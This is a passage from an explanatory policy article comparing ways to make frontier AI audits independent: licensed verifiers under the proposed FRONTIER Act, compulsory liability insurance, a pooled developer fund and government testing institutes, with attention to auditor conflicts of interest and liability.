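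Some critics want the government to evaluate AI models itself. The Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer prefers a mandatory government review of the most advanced models and considers third-party audits insufficient on their own, according to the same newsletter. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies, with high-risk systems tested in isolated government facilities before release. Government examiners would not depend on the developer for their next contract, but agencies would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists.

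Safety advocates also object to parts of the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises it for overriding state safeguards and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The July text would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in areas including third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). On 19 November Trahan outlined a revision that would preserve stronger state laws and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, but had not released the full text by the end of the month.

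If Congress passes a law with equivalent requirements, including independent audits, Illinois can designate it, and a developer that follows the federal law will then count as complying with the Illinois Act. A weaker federal law that did not override state laws would leave the Illinois audit requirement in place.

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December, and any bill still pending when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the Associated Press found no consensus on which ideas should go into a final law. None of the three speakers on the December panel expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. One of them, Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, said that his state's legislators were also considering compulsory audits but had not yet decided how to prevent conflicts of interest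 when companies choose and pay their auditors.

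## Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer: licensed verifiers, insurers, pooled funds and public institutes

Illinois's audit law and Europe's Code of Practice both let a developer choose its own examiner. Four kinds of proposal would give developers less control over that choice. A government could license the examiners, make developers buy insurance from companies that inspect them, have a shared fund choose and pay the examiners, or test the models itself. In each case, victims might be able to sue a developer that an examiner had wrongly passed, but how much the examiner itself would lose depends on the proposal.

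| | Who picks the examiner | Who pays | What the examiner loses after a wrong pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verifier | The developer, from a list of licence holders | The developer | Possibly its licence |
| Insurer | The developer, when it buys a policy | The developer, through its premium | The cost of claims, up to the policy's limit |
| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers jointly, perhaps with donors | Possibly future work from the fund |
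| Public institute | The government | Taxpayers | Credibility |

### Licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a system of "regulatory markets" in 2023. The government sets a safety outcome, such as an acceptably low risk of catastrophe, and licenses private bodies that work out how to test for it. Developers must buy oversight from one of these bodies. The government supervises the bodies and can take away their licences.

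Supporters now usually call such a body an independent verification organisation. According to AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, they argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Competing specialists, they argue, could keep improving their tests. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes the same case for flexibility.

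The policy analyst Dean Ball proposed a voluntary version. *Liability for misuse of models* says it would protect a developer that met a licensed body's standards from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. The nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation but, as Scholl points out, left out Hadfield and Clark's suggestion that private regulators could impose their own penalties. Under Fathom's version, a verifier could punish a client only by refusing to certify it, and would lose its fee by doing so.

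Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that participation in the system should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property.

Several legislatures have considered the idea. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from liability if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general, but it failed this session. Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. In spring 2026, Connecticut enacted a pilot that lets a state department approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a company in court but would not protect it completely.

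The FRONTIER Act goes further. It would make verification compulsory for developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets out the steps:

1. A would-be verifier submits its tests and methods to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and shows that it is independent of the AI industry.
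2. The developer hires one of the licensed verifiers and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
3. At least every six months, the verifier reports on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. The government and the developer receive the report at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first.
4. The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any weaknesses, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether the fixes are enough.

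Safeguards count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier that expected a model to speed up medical research could therefore accept more risk from it. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one.

### Whether the threat of losing a licence is enough

Scholl expects verifiers to do the minimum the government demands and to compete on speed and price. People who buy a building want strict fire codes because they would suffer in a fire, but some buyers of AI might prefer a developer with a lenient verifier because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Government approval did not stop rating agencies from competing for banks' business before 2008.

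The threat of losing its licence may not be enough to make a verifier strict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier makes $3 million a year from a client that would leave if the verifier became stricter. Leniency adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, after which the verifier would lose a licence worth $100 million in future profits. The expected cost of leniency is $1 million a year, less than the verifier makes from the client, so it does better by being lenient. If it also had to pay for $1 billion of damage, the expected cost would rise to $11 million a year, and it would do better by being strict.

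The FRONTIER Act removes almost all of that second cost. Victims of a catastrophe could not sue a licensed verifier unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury, and a verifier that had followed the rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. Few organisations would certify a frontier developer if one mistake could bankrupt them, but lawmakers could have capped a verifier's liability instead of nearly abolishing it.

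Fathom (2026) replies that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work "does not hold up in the field". The bill would require officials to do so, even if no disaster had occurred, when a verifier had submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. A verifier could keep its licence after a client's safeguards failed if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix, which would give it good reason to report problems in writing.

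The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. If such checks gave a lenient verifier a 10% chance of losing its licence each year, leniency in the example would cost an expected $10 million, more than the $3 million it earns. Fathom's defence therefore depends on how often officials order these assessments. Gujarat's regulator had not begun its on-site back-checks four years after reforming its audits. The bill also does not require a different verifier to carry out the repeat assessment.

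Withdrawing a licence would be harder if few other verifiers could take over the work. Freedman, who runs Fathom, and Hadfield argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio, cybersecurity firms and large audit firms already have much of the expertise. They see the obstacle as the lack of a system that requires and rewards independent work, rather than a lack of talent. Steady demand would probably attract more people, but the first verifiers would still be hard to replace. Under the bill, Congress's auditors would report every year on how many verifiers there are and what threatens their independence.

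If a government assigned verifiers at random, developers could not shop for a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. But verifiers could still compete for the government's approval if it gave more work to those whose findings held up when rechecked. Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better than compulsory verification, and it leaves open whether there should be one verifier or many.

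Even a strict verifier would need somebody to act on its findings. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model only when a catastrophe was imminent, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. Fathom wants officials to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

### Compulsory insurance

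An article in AI Frontiers, which the Institute for Law and AI republished, proposes replacing verifiers with compulsory liability insurance. A developer would have to find an insurer willing to cover the harm its models might cause. The insurer would study the developer's safeguards and set a premium based on the risk, and it could demand improvements before offering cover. If it misjudged the risk, it would pay the claims from its own capital.

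Insurers have helped to prevent accidents before. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 entrepreneurs then founded an association that inspected and insured boilers. It grew into TÜV, the inspection system that now covers products from cars to medical devices.

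An insurer may also care about harm that its client would ignore. The Institute for Law and AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next to it. The owner gains nothing from the neighbours' safety, but a company that insures the whole street against fire does. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects that insurance can reduce harm where certain distortions exist, such as when a company is "judgment-proof", meaning that it could not pay for all the damage it might do and so has too little reason to prevent the worst accidents. Trout works for the AI Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the idea.

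Compulsory insurance would do little for safety unless the law also required a high level of cover. Munich Re limits its cover for AI errors to $50 million, which would leave most of the loss uncovered in a catastrophe as the FRONTIER Act defines it, with $1 billion of property damage. A low limit also gives the insurer less reason to look for problems. If a developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, a policy capped at $50 million has an expected cost of $500,000 a year. An audit at the second of the AI Assurance Levels costs $1 million or more, so the insurer would lose money on it even if the audit removed the risk entirely. With cover of $1 billion, the expected cost would be $10 million a year and the audit would be worth buying.

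Insurers would find it hard to offer that much, because one faulty model could cause losses for thousands of clients on the same day. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already asked regulators for permission to limit their liability even for smaller risks, such as mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

Insurers also lack past losses to base premiums on. Suppose one developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $1 billion disaster and another has a 0.1% chance. Fair premiums, before costs and profit, would be $10 million and $1 million a year. But the first developer has about a 90% chance of going ten years without a disaster, and the second about 99%, so a decade without one would hardly help an insurer tell them apart. The insurer would have to rely on inspections and on the same uncertain science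 as any other examiner.

The developer would still choose its insurer and would probably take the cheapest policy. If several insurers made honest but uncertain estimates of the danger, the lowest price would tend to come from the one that underestimated it most. Unlike a verifier with legal immunity, that insurer would have to pay for its mistake, but only after the disaster.

Insurers also do not always want to investigate. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers priced risks without gaining the means to make clients reduce them. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* adds that clients fear an insurer could use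 their internal data against them in a dispute. An insurer that discovers a weakness and fails to act on it may itself face a claim, so it may prefer not to look for weaknesses.

A government could cover losses that are too large for private companies. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory programme in which developers would pay the state a fee for each large training run, priced according to risk, and recommended basing the fee on effective computing power, which also accounts for better training methods. Such a fee is easy to calculate, but unless the state adjusted it for safeguards, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. The programme would also put public money at risk, whereas the main attraction of the original idea was that insurers would risk their own capital.

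Private insurance is more promising for smaller and more frequent harms, such as costly errors by AI agents, because insurers can learn from a steady supply of claims. For catastrophic risks, Freedman and Hadfield think insurers first need a trusted third party to assess the danger. An insurer could hire that third party itself, so the developer would not choose its own examiner.

### A pooled fund, and someone to oversee the auditors

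Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would bring the first contributors together, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would decide which assessors were qualified, choose one for each company and pay them. Assessors would move to another company after a set period. They would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

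Each developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The leading companies' capital spending in 2025 ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so most would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million would cover up to ten audits at the second assurance level, or perhaps two or three years at the third. The sum is close to what the largest American companies pay their financial auditors, so cost is a weak argument against the plan.

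A developer could still influence the fund because contributions are voluntary in Koivula and Tlaie's design. A large contributor could threaten to leave after a harsh assessment. If one of five equal contributors left, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. That threat is weaker than one a company could make to an auditor it pays directly, but all five contributors would share an interest in lenient assessors.

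Compulsory payments would solve much of this problem. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company, including a levy on the whole industry, a pool run by a regulator, and payments from insurers or from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They find payment by insurers or regulators especially promising, but they don't recommend a particular system because few studies have tested any of them. The Gujarat experiment is one of those few, though it changed the auditors' pay, selection and supervision all at once.

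Somebody has to check the auditors' work, whoever pays for it. Brundage and colleagues put credible oversight of auditors first among the conditions for their plan. Their assurance levels include rules on conflicts of interest, and they also want standard terms of engagement that make it harder for developers to shop around. An overseer could enforce these rules and inspect the files behind a sample of audits, as the PCAOB does for accountants. It could also run the pool and assign auditors by expertise, so that a biologist reviews biological risks.

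The AI Evaluator Forum is the nearest thing AI evaluators have to an overseer. Eight organisations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, founded it in December 2025 to agree on common standards. It can help evaluators refuse bad terms together, but its members would be judging themselves. Under the FRONTIER Act, the overseer would be the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints. An administration that disliked strict verifiers could choose an Under Secretary who would license lenient ones, and nobody could then rely on the licence. A board with fixed terms might resist such pressure better, but governments can change boards too, as the SEC did when it replaced most of the PCAOB's members.

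### Public institutes

A government that tests models itself needs neither the developer's money nor a private auditor. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues, who estimated that METR had 21 to 50 staff. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, had far less money than the UK institute. According to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, a US bill would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Representative Obernolte hopes to pass the bill before the new Congress convenes.

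Public examiners can use classified information about weapons and foreign threats, which private evaluators would rarely see. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine industries, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies were more involved where risks were severe, claims were expensive to verify and the evidence was sensitive. The paper therefore recommends that governments take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that examine a model's internals. Private auditors could handle governance, security and black-box tests under public supervision.

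Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this work, though they call the estimate rough. They compared what governments have chosen to do in other industries but did not measure whether public auditors do better audits, which would have been stronger evidence.

Britain's AI Security Institute does not claim to certify models as safe. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it judged the science "too nascent" for that. It also wrote that its automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, and that its deepest investigations take several weeks. A developer that gives the institute one week before a launch rules out those investigations without refusing any particular request.

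The institute publishes more about its methods and findings than most government testers, though Brundage and colleagues still consider the amount limited. Developers also publish some of its findings, as Anthropic did with the unfavourable finding about Claude Mythos 5. In July 2025 Britain announced a joint test of AI agents with seven other countries and the European Commission. The United States belonged to the same international network of institutes but did not take part.

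Public institutes depend on politicians instead of customers. A minister who wants AI companies to invest in the country may not welcome a report that delays one of their products. The British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the international network dropped "Safety" from its name that December. The new names suggest that governments' priorities had changed, though they don't prove that the tests did. The Associated Press reports that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry and resisted measures that might hold it back. CAISI belongs to a department that he controls, and its proposed funding would run out after three years. Scholl doubts that any official arrangement can protect technical findings from politics, and points out that evidence of vaccines' safety has not kept vaccines out of politics.

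Secure funding, fixed terms for directors and a duty to publish would make interference harder. Private evaluators could also repeat some of the public tests, so a government that suppressed a result could not be sure of keeping it secret.

### Why independent money does not guarantee independence

Taxpayers fund the British institute and donors provide most of METR's money, but both need developers to give them access. Developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, and Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could endanger their access to future models. Payment would not change this, because an evaluator that loses a client can look for other income but cannot get that company's internal records elsewhere. If Anthropic stopped cooperating with the British institute, the institute's £66 million would not get it access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

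A developer can also reduce an evaluator's access without breaking off relations. It can supply a model late, offer fewer versions or make key staff unavailable, and give a plausible reason each time. The evaluator then has to decide whether to complain publicly and risk losing its remaining access. This pressure can affect even an evaluator that refuses payment, as METR showed when it admitted softening its report on four developers to preserve relationships.

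Verifiers under the FRONTIER Act would have the opposite weakness, because they would have a legal right to see the evidence but would depend on developers for their fees. A developer could still replace a verifier it found too demanding. If it refused access to the evidence, it would face a fine of up to $1 million a day. For the smallest company the rule covers, with $5 billion in revenue over three years, the maximum fine is about 22% of average daily revenue. It would matter much less to a company ten times that size.

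Lawmakers could combine the legal right of access with a pooled fund, so that a developer would control neither the examiner's income nor the evidence it sees. The closest existing arrangement is the European Commission's power to appoint independent experts and require a developer to give them access, though the Commission can use it only case by case. Representative Jayapal's proposed charter authority would make testing routine. Companies would pay for it through compulsory charter fees, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). But companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their charters, so the largest developers' approvals would face the most political pressure.
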